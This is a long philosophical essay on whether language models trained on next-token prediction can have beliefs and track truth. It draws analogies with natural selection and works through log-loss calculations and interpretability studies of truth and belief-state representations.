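*Deflating Deflationism* describes a related argument about origins that is harder to dismiss. On this view, a system could learn to produce coherent text either by training as a next-word predictor or by living among speakers whose intentions it has to work out, but only the second history produces an understanding of meaning. Someone who holds this view can accept that prediction produces useful internal mechanisms and still deny that they amount to understanding, because they have the wrong history. The reply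 that truth can be a means to prediction does not address this. But defenders of the view have to explain why that history is necessary. Teleosemantics also makes history matter, and Goldstein and Levinstein use it to argue that language models do represent the world.

Shanahan claims that a model's mechanisms *cannot* be sensitive to truth, but the reply treats whether they are as an empirical question. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* similarly argues that facts about a model's architecture, learning objective, size and training data often aren't enough to settle disputes about what it can do, and that researchers also need to study the behaviour and inner workings of trained models.

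Smolin and Wilder take this approach to belief. They infer a belief from a model's behaviour and test how well it predicts the model's outputs. They find that it is useful to describe highly capable models as having beliefs, and that the predictions are generally better for more capable models. Such an experiment still relies on a view about what counts as a belief, which is presumably why Levinstein and Herrmann call the question only "largely" empirical.

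Strand (c), that the model has no access to a reality against which it could check its words, remains mostly unanswered. In the 2023 preprint, Levinstein and Herrmann concede that they have not fully answered the related worry that language models make predictions without any model of the world. They say a sceptic could reply that, even if training led a model to track something like truth, the internal state involved is not the kind of thing that can be true or false.

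In the published version, Levinstein and Herrmann respond to Shanahan's claim that a believer must be able to update its beliefs in light of evidence from the world. They think this is false, but they add that language models could update their beliefs in two ways if they had any. During training, gradient descent changes the weights. After training, a model can still use new information in its prompt. If a user writes that the Angels traded Trout this morning, the model can take this into account for the rest of the conversation. Levinstein and Herrmann consider this a legitimate, though temporary, form of updating.

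Goldstein and Levinstein use the same point against an argument based on the philosopher Grace Helton's work. Helton holds that people have a belief only if they ought to revise it when given strong counter-evidence, and that they ought to revise it only if they can. A critic might conclude that a model with fixed weights has no beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that the model's activations change in response to the prompt, so they could be beliefs even if the information stored in the weights could not.

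These answers show that a model can revise what it says, but not that it can check whether the revision is correct. If the user lied about the trade, a bare-bones model could not look up the team's roster to find out.

This limit is more important given Shanahan's 2024 note, where he says that the idea of belief is tied to behaviour and that it is misleading to speak of the beliefs of something completely passive. He does not mention Levinstein and Herrmann, but his point applies to their example of the investor. She reads reports, buys shares, sometimes loses money and changes her mind, whereas a bare-bones model does nothing until someone builds it into a larger system.

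## What does the comparison with humans shaped by natural selection show?

Human evolution seems to show that optimising for something other than truth can produce beliefs where there were none. Our remote ancestors were single cells that had no beliefs. Natural selection kept whatever helped their descendants reproduce, and some of those descendants now have beliefs. The cases of the investor and the baseball fan don't show this, because both people had beliefs before anyone set them a task.

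The parity argument treats this history as a precedent for language models.

1. Natural selection favoured human traits for their effect on fitness, which is an organism's expected success at leaving descendants, and not for their relation to truth.
2. Human beings have beliefs.
3. Therefore a process that optimises for something other than truth can produce systems that have beliefs.

The comparison shows only that a process that rewards something other than truth can produce beliefs. That is enough to refute the argument that a language model has no beliefs because its training rewarded prediction and not truth. It is not evidence that any particular model has beliefs, since natural selection also produced sponges, which have none.

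A critic might reject the first premise and say that selection did favour true beliefs, because they helped people survive. The critic would then be accepting that truth can be a means to something else, and the only remaining question would be whether it is a means to predicting text.

### Evolution, prediction and thought

The blogger Scott Alexander gave a popular version of the comparison in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, published on Astral Codex Ten in February 2026. He argues that people who call an AI "just a next-token predictor" are confusing levels of optimisation. Evolution shaped humans for survival and reproduction, but a student working on a maths problem is just doing maths. She isn't thinking about sex, or reasoning that the right answer will lead to a good grade, a good job and eventually children.

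For human beings, Alexander's outermost level is evolution, which optimised the genome. The genome is too small to hold everything a person needs to know, such as her native vocabulary or her mother's face, so people evolved ways of learning instead. Alexander thinks the most powerful of these is predictive coding, in which the brain constantly predicts what the senses will deliver next and adjusts its connections to reduce the error. Someone who meets a tiger will predict the next few seconds better if she knows that tigers pounce. Learning to predict therefore builds a model of the world, which people use in ordinary thinking.

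For AI, the companies that design the models take the place of evolution. They also found it inefficient to write everything in by hand, so they used a learning method, next-token prediction. Alexander thinks this method, too, has probably built a model of the world.

He admits that the simple analogy is "slightly off" because it compares reproduction, which belongs to the outer level in humans, with next-token prediction, which belongs to the inner level in AI. When the levels match, reproduction corresponds to the companies' profits, and predicting tokens corresponds to predicting sense data. He keeps the simple version because he thinks it may be better for teaching the point.

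Each version has a weakness. The simple one relies on natural selection, which few people in this debate dispute, but selection optimised genomes, and genomes have no beliefs. A critic can say that evolution only made creatures that were able to learn, and that their beliefs came from what they learned in the world. The matched version answers this objection by treating learning itself as a kind of prediction, but it depends on predictive coding, a theory of how the brain works that has not been established. Alexander suggests, in what he calls an oversimplification, that children learn to add partly because only addition predicts the teacher's next word after "three plus three is". But a child can also learn the answer by counting apples.

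### Adaptations and drives

Alexander also mentions a monk who swears an oath of celibacy. The monk makes this decision with a brain that evolution optimised to promote reproduction, and the decision leaves him childless.

John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, two founders of evolutionary psychology, explained such cases by arguing that organisms execute adaptations rather than maximise fitness. Eliezer Yudkowsky's post *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* illustrates this with taste buds. Fifty thousand years ago, taste buds led people to sugar and fat, which were scarce and essential. In rich countries today, excess calories do harm, but taste buds have not changed and ice cream still tastes good. LessWrong's *Adaptation executors* points out that if taste buds adjusted to maximise fitness, people who ate too many calories and too few micronutrients would start to find lettuce delicious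 and cheeseburgers disgusting.

Log loss similarly helps to explain how a language model's mechanisms came to exist, but nothing in them has to aim at a low loss for them to run.

The comparison fails in one respect, because the monk can avoid reproducing but a base model cannot avoid predicting. The model's only output is a set of probabilities for the next token, so "all it does is predict" is closer to literally true of a base model than "all they do is reproduce" is of people. The parity argument still holds, because the form of a system's output does not determine how the system produces it.

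An adaptation can also succeed without any belief. Our ancestors needed calories, and they evolved a liking for sweetness, which helped them get calories without requiring any beliefs about nutrition. Training might similarly give a model habits that lower the loss but have little to do with truth.

Hunger is a more promising case. In *Willpower, Human and Machine*, published in Astral Codex Ten, Alexander describes how evolution at first built in specific behaviours, such as growing towards light, and later gave animals drives that they had to find ways to satisfy. Evolution gave him hunger, for example, and he worked out for himself that he could satisfy it by opening his fridge and eating a slice of Swiss cheese. A hungry animal needs information about where the food is, and that information can serve it as Sydney's belief about the beer serves her. A base model has no obvious counterpart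 to hunger, which is a serious gap in the comparison for anyone who, like Stalnaker, ties belief to desire.

### Genes and tokens

*LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (Grzankowski, Downes and Forber, 2024) takes its analogy from a dispute about what natural selection acts on. According to the gene's-eye view, which George Williams proposed in 1966 and Richard Dawkins made famous, it acts only on genes. The paper reports general agreement that this view no longer explains enough. For instance, some genes spread by making extra copies of themselves within the genome, often disrupting the production of proteins. Selection on genes favours this copying while selection on whole genomes opposes it, so a biologist who considers only genes will miss the conflict.

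The philosopher David Hull dealt with such cases by distinguishing replicators from interactors. Replicators are the units that get copied, such as genes. Interactors are the units that interact with the environment, such as animals, and their success affects which replicators get copied. Biologists need both to explain evolution.

Grzankowski and his co-authors think that people who say a model "just" predicts the next token make the same mistake as people who consider only genes. The model assembles a paragraph by predicting tokens, but that does not explain how the paragraph is organised. They imagine one model trained to answer questions about baseball and another trained to give baking advice. Both predict tokens, so token prediction cannot explain why the baseball model can name pitchers from the 1970s but cannot help someone whisk an egg. The same problem arose with the word-pair table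 and the transformer.

They also argue that learning and evolution are mathematically alike. In a simple form of reinforcement learning, each response has a weight, and the system chooses a response at random with probability proportional to its weight. When a response succeeds, its weight increases. If two responses start with a weight of 1 each and the first succeeds twice, gaining 1 each time, the weights become 3 and 1, and the system has a three in four chance of choosing the first response next. The same weights can describe a population in which three out of four animals produce the first response because animals that did so left more offspring. The proportions change in the same way in both cases.

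This link is weaker than it looks for a base model, because pretraining does not try responses at random and strengthen those that succeed. The mathematics fits some forms of post-training better. Grzankowski and colleagues also set aside whether language models are sensitive to meaning. Their analogy is a reason to look for explanations above the level of the token, but those explanations may not mention beliefs.

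### Differences between evolution and training

Unlike gradient descent, mutation is random, but Goldstein and Levinstein considered this difference unimportant for teleosemantics. It doesn't affect the parity argument either, which concerns what a process optimises for and not where its variations come from. But it does matter to the claim that language models are like people inside, since two different ways of searching may find different mechanisms for the same job. Levinstein and Herrmann make a related point by adapting an image from the philosopher W. V. Quine. They compare models trained on the same language to bushes trimmed into identical elephants. The bushes look alike from outside, but their twigs and branches fill out the shape differently.

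A second difference is that a genome contains relatively little of what a person knows, while training stores both general skills and particular facts in the same weights. Pretraining is therefore something like evolution and childhood combined. This is compatible with the simple parity argument, because the human process as a whole still began without beliefs and ended with them. But a critic may hold that beliefs can come only from an individual's experience of the world. Evolution is not a counterexample to that view, so a defender of language models would have to rely on Alexander's inner level, where human learning is also prediction.

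The most important difference is in how errors are penalized. A mouse that mistakes a cat for a shadow may die, whatever other mice think, but training doesn't penalize a model for placing Uganda south of Rwanda if the texts it is trained on make the same mistake.

Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023), in *Predictive Minds*, examine this difference using active inference, the theory that living things reduce the gap between what they predict and what they sense, either by changing their predictions or by acting on the world. The researchers think language models fit the theory in most respects but lack a tight loop between acting and perceiving the results. A model's words affect the world, for instance when someone follows its advice, but in 2023 little of that effect returned to the model through training.

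They ask the reader to imagine having no sensory input except overheard conversations, which switch every few minutes to different speakers in a different year. In one, a woman draws her sword and denounces heretics. This could be history, a fantasy tale or a video game, and a good guess about the next words has to allow for all three. To such a listener, imaginary worlds would seem as real as current affairs. The researchers therefore expect models trained on such input to produce some false statements.

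The difference does not undermine the parity argument, because training penalizes wrong tokens and selection penalizes leaving fewer offspring, and neither penalizes falsehood itself. But it weakens the further inference that training has probably made models track the truth because selection made people do so. A mouse can die as a direct result of being wrong about cats, whereas training penalizes a model's errors about Burundi only if they lead it to predict the wrong words.

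### When is it worth responding to the world?

Philosophers disagree about whether natural selection favours true beliefs even in animals. Quine wrote in 1969 that creatures which are always wrong in their inductions have a "pathetic but praiseworthy tendency" to die before they reproduce. Dennett claimed in 1987 that natural selection guarantees that most of an organism's beliefs will be true. Richard Feldman cautions that even if rational strategies would be advantageous, it does not follow that we use them.

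A simple model in Roche and Sober's *Hypotheses that Attribute False Beliefs* supports the optimists. Suppose every organism in a population has to judge the same proposition, which is true with probability p, and that each does better if it judges correctly. Its expected payoff is

p × [x + b₁(1 − e₁)] + (1 − p) × [y + b₂(1 − e₂)]

Here x and y are the payoffs for judging wrongly when the proposition is true and when it is false, b₁ and b₂ are the gains from judging correctly, and e₁ and e₂ are the probabilities of error. If organisms differ only in their errors, the one that makes the fewest is the fittest. On this model, organisms have false beliefs only because selection can only work with the variations that occur. The paper compares this to zebras, which would also do better against lions if they had machine guns.

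The model assumes that every organism forms a belief about the proposition. An example with a predator shows when forming a belief at all is worthwhile. Suppose that a predator is present 5% of the time, that capture reduces fitness by 100 units and that fleeing reduces it by 2. An animal that stays when the predator is present gets caught. The animal may have a cue, such as a smell, that is right equally often whether or not the predator is there.

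| Policy | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Never flee | 5.00 |
| Always flee | 2.00 |
| Flee on a cue that is right 90% of the time | 0.78 |
| Flee on a cue that is right 60% of the time | 2.82 |

With the 90% cue, the animal flees from nine predators out of ten and gets caught by the tenth. It also flees from one in ten of the occasions when there is nothing there. The average cost is

0.05 × (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 100) + 0.95 × (0.1 × 2) = 0.78

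The 60% cue is better than guessing, but an animal that follows it does worse than one that always flees. Fleeing is the better choice whenever the probability of a predator is above 2%, because the expected loss from staying is then more than 2. When the 90% cue indicates no predator, the probability of one falls from 5% to about 0.6%, so the animal does better to stay. When the 60% cue indicates no predator, the probability is still 3.4%, so the animal should flee anyway. With these losses, a cue has to be right about 72% of the time before following it is better than always fleeing.

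Levinstein and Herrmann allow that some organisms get no benefit from having beliefs. An animal that always flees is one example, since it does not need a belief about predators, or even a sense of smell. Selection for false beliefs is different, because an organism with false beliefs still has beliefs.

Elliott Sober, a philosopher of biology and Roche's co-author, examined this choice in *The adaptive advantage of learning and a priori prejudice*, a chapter first published in 1994. An organism that sees a tiger can judge whether the tiger is dangerous from evidence, such as whether it is wagging its tail. Or the organism can rely on what Sober calls an a priori prejudice and make the same judgement whatever it sees. Roche and Sober later summarised the result as showing that the prejudiced organism sometimes does better.

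Peter Godfrey-Smith's *The signal detection model*, a chapter of his 1996 book on the evolution of mind, also counts the resources an animal uses to detect a cue. If the nerves and brain tissue that detect the 90% cue add 1.5 units to the animal's losses each time, its total rises to 2.28, and it would do better to flee without checking. Godfrey-Smith also allows for organisms that can improve their cues, for which checking may be better.

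*The Evolution of Bayesian Updating* shows generally that, for animals that respond to cues, the policy with the highest expected reproductive output chooses, for each cue, the action with the highest expected output given that cue. An animal with this policy behaves *as if* it had credences about the world and updated them correctly. A dispositionalist or an interpretationist might count that as a rudimentary belief if the behaviour were rich enough. A representationalist would not, because a reflex that moves the legs in response to a smell could produce the same behaviour.

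### Better safe than sorry

Stephen Stich, the leading critic of the optimistic view, argued in 1990 that natural selection may favour an animal that infers danger from very slight evidence, because "it is often better to be safe (and wrong) than sorry". Such an animal will have more false beliefs than one that waits for stronger evidence.

*The selective advantage of representing correctly* (Nanay 2023) illustrates the argument with two mice. Mouse A runs away if anything approaches. Mouse B runs only if the thing smells like a cat and has visible whiskers, so it has fewer false alarms but misses cats without whiskers.

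Suppose that 100 things approach each mouse and that five of them are cats, one of which has no whiskers. As in the predator example, fleeing counts as a loss of 2 and capture as a loss of 100. Mouse A flees every time and loses 200. Mouse B flees from the four cats with whiskers and is caught by the fifth, for an expected loss of 108, so the more discriminating mouse does better in this environment. (These are averages over many mice, since a mouse that gets caught has no later encounters.) If capture counted as a loss of 300, mouse B would lose 308 and mouse A would do better.

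Godfrey-Smith showed that "reliable" can mean two things in cases like this. Cartesian reliability is the probability that a cat is there, given that the mouse thinks so. Jamesian reliability is the probability that the mouse thinks a cat is there, given that one is. Mouse A has a Cartesian reliability of 5% and a Jamesian reliability of 100%, while mouse B has 100% and 80%. Often an animal can improve one only by reducing the other, and the best balance depends on how much each kind of error harms the animal, so selection does not favour either kind of reliability in every environment.

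But mouse A's behaviour does not show that it has false beliefs. It might have an accurate credence of 5% that a cat is approaching and flee because that risk is too high. Similarly, when an animal follows the 90% cue, only about 32% of its alarms are real, because occasions without a predator are so much more common. Most of these alarms are false if each is a belief that a predator is present, but they are accurate if each is a credence of about 0.32. Stich's argument is therefore much weaker for creatures that have degrees of belief than for those that can only believe something or not.

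Dennett replied that false beliefs are useful only in rare circumstances, but Nanay finds this unconvincing. *The Evolution of Misbelief*, a later work by McKay and Dennett, still treats true beliefs as adaptive by default. It makes an exception for some positive illusions, which McKay and Dennett think evolution has favoured because the false beliefs themselves are useful.

Christopher Stephens, who developed his own models of the problem in 2001, also thinks "better safe than sorry" arguments have limited scope, as he explains in a comment on Evolving Thoughts' *The evolution of common sense on Scientific American*. One reason to expect limits is that an animal may use the same belief for several purposes. A mouse that believes there are cats everywhere will run away in time, but it may starve if it also uses that belief to choose where to feed and nest. A reflex that serves only one purpose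 does not have this problem.

Roche and Sober found a different reason why an animal with more false beliefs may be fitter. They describe two frogs that live among flies and BBs, the small pellets that people fire from air guns. The safe frog has a single category, "fly or BB". It is never wrong about whether something belongs to this category, and it eats everything that does. The risky frog tries to tell flies from BBs and sometimes makes mistakes. It does better than the safe frog whenever

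c × s₂ × (1 − e₂) > b × s₁ × e₁

The left side is the harm it avoids by not eating BBs, where c is the harm from eating one, s₂ is how often BBs appear, and e₂ is the probability of mistaking a BB for a fly. The right side is the benefit it loses by not eating flies, where b is the benefit of eating one, s₁ is how often flies appear, and e₁ is the probability of mistaking a fly for a BB.

In one of their examples, BBs appear five times as often as flies, and eating a BB does the frog 40 times as much harm as eating a fly does it good. A frog that was wrong half the time would easily do better than the safe frog. So would one that was wrong 99% of the time, because it would occasionally refuse a BB, though Roche and Sober allow that such a frog might not count as distinguishing flies from BBs. An animal can avoid error by using categories too broad to be of much use, and selection may favour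 one that makes finer distinctions and gets some of them wrong.

### Plantinga and Hoffman

The philosopher Alvin Plantinga turned these doubts into an argument against the view that human minds evolved without God. He argued in the early 1990s that if they did, we have no reason to think our beliefs are true, including our belief in evolution. Selection acts on behaviour, and false beliefs can combine to produce the right behaviour. Nanay gives an example, though not on Plantinga's behalf. Someone who mistakes a chocolate cake for a tiger and thinks tigers are delicious will eat the cake.

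But this is good luck and probably won't last, because the same person will try to eat the next real tiger. Nanay therefore thinks the interesting question is whether selection favours reliable ways of forming beliefs, not whether a single true belief is useful.

Scientific American's *The Evolution of Common Sense* sets out the general form of such arguments, following the philosopher Guy Kahane. A belief is unjustified because the process that explains why a person holds it is "off-track", meaning that it does not track the truth. The weak step is inferring that selection is off-track because it tracks fitness, which is the goal-versus-means fallacy again, applied to people. John Wilkins, describing joint work in Evolving Thoughts' *Travel diary 11 Notre Dame*, replies that the argument fails wherever evolution tracks fitness *by* tracking truth. The argument might still work against religious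 or moral beliefs, if their usefulness does not depend on their truth.

Plantinga's argument would not help the sequence-prediction objection even if it succeeded. Plantinga assumes that people have beliefs. He questions only whether we can trust them. The parallel argument about language models would be that their beliefs are unreliable.

*Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, by Prakash, Stephens (a different Stephens), the cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman and others, makes a similar claim about perception. It uses evolutionary game theory to compare two kinds of creature. One works out the single most probable state of the world and acts on it. The other ignores which state is most probable and chooses whatever has the highest expected fitness. The paper argues that selection will generally favour the second.

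In the predator example, after an alarm from the 90% cue, there is still a 68% chance that there is no predator. A truth-seeking creature that acted on this most probable state would never flee, and its average loss would be 5. Its rival, which flees on the alarm, would lose only 0.78. But the truth-seeking creature does badly only because it ignores the 32% chance that there is a predator. If it kept its full credences and weighed them by the possible losses, it would also flee on the alarm and do exactly as well as its rival. So the comparison is a good argument against acting on one's best guess, but a much weaker one against tracking the truth.

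Hoffman's group also argue that perceptions need not resemble the world. Suppose an animal can see only two colours, and both too little water and too much are deadly to it. It would do better to see moderate amounts as green and both extremes as red than to see small amounts as red and large ones as green. Its colours would not reflect the order of the quantities, but they would still vary with whether the amount was moderate and guide what the animal did, which is a success by the standard of truth-tracking. If the animal also needed to know whether it could wade across, though, seeing red would not be enough, because red could mean either too little water or too much.

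Nanay argues that selection favours reliable ways of representing the properties an animal needs to represent in order to carry out an action at all. An animal that eats only apples might look for things that are red and round, and whether this works depends on how many poisonous mushrooms are also red and round. But once it reaches for an apple, it has to represent the apple's position, size and weight correctly, or the animal will miss the apple or drop it.

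A base model's only action is to assign probabilities to tokens, so the closest equivalents of the apple's position and size are properties of the upcoming text, such as whether a noun comes next or whether the speaker is about to disagree. If Nanay's argument applies to base models, it gives a reason to expect them to be accurate about these properties. It may also give a reason to expect them to be accurate about Burundi, depending on how far the facts about Burundi determine what people write.

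## When does predicting text reward tracking the truth?

How much the facts about Burundi help a model predict text depends on what log loss penalises and on how reliable the writers are.

### What log loss rewards

A scoring rule penalises a forecaster according to the probability she gave to what then happened. Statisticians call a rule strictly proper if she can minimise her expected penalty only by reporting the probabilities she actually holds. Log loss has this property. If an event has probability p and she reports q, her expected loss is

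−p × ln(q) − (1 − p) × ln(1 − q)

and this is lowest when q equals p. That is why, when "Angels" followed a word three times out of four, a probability of 0.75 did better than 0.5 or 0.9.

Other penalties can reward exaggeration. Suppose the penalty were 1 minus the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A forecaster who gave "Angels" 0.75 would expect an average penalty of 0.375, and she could cut it to 0.25 by claiming to be certain. Under log loss, the same claim would bring an infinite penalty if she were wrong.

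A language model predicts the next token, and an accurate probability for a token may differ from an accurate probability for the claim it helps to express. Suppose someone must forecast what tomorrow's newspaper will say about today's weather. Under log loss, she gets the best expected score by reporting her actual probabilities for what the newspaper will print. Looking out of the window will help her if the newspaper is accurate, but if it prints "sunny" every day, she should forecast "sunny" even during a thunderstorm.

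Strict propriety also tells us only where the loss is lowest, not whether gradient descent will get there.

### A variable for the facts

Someone predicting the tosses of a bent coin sees only heads and tails, but she can estimate the coin's bias and use it to predict the next toss. Levinstein and Herrmann use this example to explain latent variables, which are unobserved quantities that a predictor uses to predict observed ones. They would be fairly surprised if there were no useful way to describe language models as using latent variables. The true answer to a question could be one such variable.

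Suppose that a body of text contains many questions with two possible answers, such as whether Burundi lies north or south of Rwanda, and that each answer is true equally often. A model that guesses gives each answer a probability of 0.5 and loses −ln(0.5), or 0.693, every time. Now suppose that writers give the true answer 90% of the time. A model that has a variable for the true answer, and has learned how reliable the writers are, can give that answer 0.9. Its average loss is

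−0.9 × ln(0.9) − 0.1 × ln(0.1) = 0.325

The saving depends on how often the writers are right.

| Writers are right | Loss of a guesser | Loss of a model that tracks the true answer |
|---|---|---|
| 95% of the time | 0.693 | 0.199 |
| 90% of the time | 0.693 | 0.325 |
| 50% of the time | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 20% of the time | 0.693 | 0.500 |

If writers are right half the time, their answers carry no information about the truth, and a model gains nothing by tracking it. If they are right only 20% of the time, tracking the truth helps again, because a model can use the true answer to predict that most writers will give the other one. Answers sampled from such a model would be false 80% of the time, even though the model computes them from a variable that tracks the truth. So a base model that repeats a popular mistake may still track the truth.

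These savings occur only where a text raises the question. If one token in a million depends on where Burundi is, a saving of 0.368 on that token lowers the average loss by less than a millionth. Some animals do better without a cue that takes a lot of resources to use, and a small model may likewise do better to use its limited weights for something that comes up more often.

### Several kinds of writer

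Most training data include text from both reliable and unreliable writers. Suppose half the answers about some subject come from popular writers who are right 20% of the time, and half come from experts who are right 95% of the time. Suppose too that the style of a text shows which kind of writer produced it.

A model that tracks the true answer but not the style has a loss of 0.682, hardly better than guessing, because the true answer appears in only 57.5% of the texts. A model that tracks the style but not the true answer has a loss of 0.693, the same as guessing. A model that tracks both gives the true answer a probability of 0.95 in expert texts and 0.2 in popular ones, and its average loss is 0.349. Here, information about the world reduces the loss much more when the model also has information about the writer.

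A model could also reach 0.349 by storing two answers to each question, one for experts and one for popular writers. But it would have to store another answer to every question for each kind of writer added. With 1,000 questions and ten kinds of writer, it would need 10,000 stored answers. If it instead stored one fact per question and one reliability per kind of writer, it would need only 1,010 items.

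Sharing the fact also helps with questions that the model has met in only one kind of text. Suppose it has read a single expert's answer to a new question. That answer is true with probability 0.95, so a popular writer will agree with it with probability

0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.23

The model can therefore assign the opposite answer a probability of 0.77 in popular texts, for an expected loss of 0.539. A model that stored popular answers separately would have no answer stored yet, and its expected loss would be 0.693. With unlimited text and storage, both models would reach the same loss, so the advantage of sharing the fact comes from the limits on text and storage.

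The calculation assumes that a writer's reliability on one question predicts her reliability on others. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, tested what happens with and without this regularity. They trained a small transformer on equations from seven imaginary writers. Each operator had a "true" meaning and a "false" one, so one writer might add where another subtracted. In one version, some writers used the true meaning at least 80% of the time for every operator, and others at most 20% of the time. The model then predicted true answers for the reliable writers and false answers for the unreliable ones, even on an operator it had never seen those writers use. In the other version, the writers whose equations included that operator in training were each right about some operators and wrong about others. The model then predicted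 false answers even for the most truthful writer, apparently because the most similar writer in its training data was wrong about that operator.

But the model apparently computed both the true and the false answer and then picked one to suit the writer, rather than combining one stored fact with the writer's reliability. Joshi and colleagues trained probes, which are small classifiers that predict a property from a model's activations. Whichever writer the model was imitating, the probes could recover the true answer in at least 91% of cases and the false answer in at least 79%, far more often than the answer to an unrelated operation. Computing both makes sense for these equations, because knowing the sum isn't enough to work out what a writer who subtracts will say. If there were only two possible answers, knowing the true one would be enough to identify the false one.

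Real texts rarely announce how reliable they are, so a model may have to infer it from earlier claims in the same text. A reader who meets the claim that the Moon landing was a hoax can expect further falsehoods. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, worked out how much such an inference is worth in a simple case. Each text makes two claims. With probability ρ both are true, and otherwise each is a random choice from a long list of possible answers. If the model knows the facts and can tell from the first claim which kind of text it is reading, its loss on the second claim falls by

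−ρ × ln(ρ) − (1 − ρ) × ln(1 − ρ)

as the list of possible answers grows without limit. The saving is 0.693 when half of the texts are truthful but only 0.056 when 99% are. A model in a world of honest writers would have little to gain from checking whether a text is true, though it would still gain a great deal from knowing the facts.

Ravfogel and colleagues supported the claim that falsehoods cluster in real text with news articles in which annotators had labelled each event as certainly true, certainly false, or less than certain. Among the certain events, about 2% were false, and two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as chance would predict. This is weaker support than it seems, because such labels usually record whether the article presents an event as having happened. An accurate report that a strike did not take place would count as a "false" event,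 so a cluster of these events doesn't show that an article contains lies or mistakes.

### Truth and common opinion

I have called the model's variable "the true answer", but log loss does not always justify that name. If writers are right 90% of the time, the true answer is also the one most writers give, so a variable for "what people usually say" would lower the loss just as much. If writers are right 20% of the time, the common answer is always false, but a model could store that answer, give it a probability of 0.8, and get the same loss as a model that stored the true one.

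Experts alone do not remove the ambiguity. A model could store the popular answer to each question, learn that experts contradict it 95% of the time, and make the same predictions as a model that stored the true answer. The equations of Joshi and colleagues have the same ambiguity, since the researchers chose at random which meaning of each operator to call true. Swapping the labels after training would not have changed the model or its loss.

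If popular writers are usually right about some questions and usually wrong about others, a model needs to distinguish the true answer from the popular one to predict both them and experts well. Suppose that experts are 95% reliable on every question. A variable for the true answer then predicts the experts on all questions, while a variable for the popular answer has to be reversed on the questions that popular writers usually get wrong. The model could store either the true answer or the popular answer, along with which questions those are. These two options also have the same loss, but in both cases the model has the information about what is true.

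Facts also affect text in ways that opinions about them do not. Suppose again that the geography books wrongly put Uganda south of Rwanda, but that lorry drivers' logs list border posts in the order the drivers reached them. A driver who goes south from Rwanda arrives in Burundi, so a model can predict these logs better if it represents the real layout of the countries. It might still complete a sentence in a geography book with "Uganda", and log loss does not require it to use the same mechanism for both tasks.

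If a mistake is universal and the truth leaves no trace in the training text, log loss does not reward a model for representing the truth. Developers could later reward the correct answer directly, but they would have to know it.

Experiments with contradictory texts show how little the training loss itself rewards truth. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small transformers on mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that matched these frequencies would give half its probability to the correct solution and half to all possible wrong ones combined. The errors were random in one version of the text and followed a consistent false rule for each type of problem in another.

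When the errors were random, a model with 86 million weights assigned 59.0% of the probability to the correct solution. When the errors were consistent, it assigned 48.8%, slightly below 50% mostly because the wrong solutions were slightly shorter. The same contrast appeared in models with up to 3 billion weights. When the consistent false system supplied 80% of the solutions, a model with 86 million weights or fewer rated the false solution as more likely in 90% of comparisons.

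Log loss on these texts is lowest at exactly 50%, because it is strictly proper and each solution appears once. So the extra nine points for truth over random error must come from how a network learns before it reaches that minimum. A natural explanation is that the correct rule applies to every problem, whereas the model has to memorise random errors one at a time. Krestnikov first proposed a similar explanation, based on how compactly each set of solutions can be described, but withdrew it after two experiments failed to support it. The model also gave the truth somewhat more probability than one consistent false rule, which altered only a single multiplication in each problem. These results come from small models and artificial texts, but they suggest that a model can give a consistent falsehood as much probability as the truth if writers repeat it as often.

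### Tracking hidden states

The two-answer questions used a single hidden fact. A more general result from the mathematics of prediction covers processes with hidden states. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) used this result in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* to predict what they would find inside a trained model.

One of their examples is a machine that prints 0, then 1, then a random digit, and repeats. It has three hidden states, one for each step in the cycle. An observer sees only the digits, so even if she knows exactly how the machine works, she still has to work out where it is in the cycle.

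Suppose she starts with a probability of 1/3 for each state and sees a 1. Either it was the fixed 1 and a random digit comes next, or it was the random digit and a 0 comes next. The first possibility is twice as likely, because a random digit is 1 only half the time, so the probabilities are now 2/3 and 1/3. If she then sees a 0, either it was the random digit and the fixed 0 comes next, or it was the fixed 0 and a 1 comes next, and these are equally likely. At each step she multiplies the probability of each state by the probability that it would print the observed digit, moves the result to the state that follows, and rescales the results so they sum to 1.

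After "1, 0" she gives the next digit even odds, just as she did before seeing anything. But if that digit turns out to be 0, she can be certain that a 1 will follow. An observer who remembered only that last 0 would give a 1 a probability of only 2/3. So to predict every digit as well as possible, she has to keep information that doesn't affect her prediction of the next one.

Cosma Shalizi and James Crutchfield published the general result in 2001. It covers predictors that carry a summary of the past from one step to the next. For such a predictor to predict every next token as well as possible, its summary has to contain all the information about the past that helps to predict the entire future. For a process with hidden states, a probability distribution over those states contains this information. Shai and colleagues caution that the implication for transformers is much less obvious.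 A transformer can look back at the earlier tokens, so it need not put everything into one summary.

They tested it by training small transformers on the output of processes whose hidden states they had designed. One process had three hidden states and produced the letters A, B and C. For any sequence of letters, the researchers could calculate the ideal probabilities of the three states and plot them as a point inside a triangle. The points for all possible sequences form a fractal. The researchers then found a linear formula that reproduced this fractal from the 64 numbers in the model's final activations. The formula also worked on sequences that they had not used to find it. When they shuffled the points so that each sequence had the wrong one, the pattern collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

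A second process printed two random digits followed by a third showing whether the first two differed. Many distributions over the hidden states of this process lead to the same probabilities for the next digit. If the model kept only what it needed to predict the next digit, its activations should not distinguish these distributions. But distances between its activations matched distances between the ideal distributions closely (an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) and matched distances between next-digit probabilities poorly (0.31). The researchers found this information only when they combined the activations from all the layers.

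The experiment is strong evidence that training on next-token prediction can produce states that represent something other than the next token. Shai and colleagues call these "belief states", a technical term for a probability distribution over hidden states, which does not imply that they are beliefs in the philosopher's sense. The processes had at most five hidden states and three tokens, and the researchers did not test whether the model used these representations to update its predictions. Other researchers have looked for similar structure in models trained on board games and ordinary text.

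Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, give a related theorem for text that depends on hidden concepts, such as topic or sentiment. If a model predicts perfectly and the text nearly determines those concepts, then under some further conditions the model's final activations are approximately a linear function of the logarithms of the concepts' probabilities. The theorem applies only to the concepts that generate the text, so it would cover the truth of a claim only if that truth were one of those concepts.

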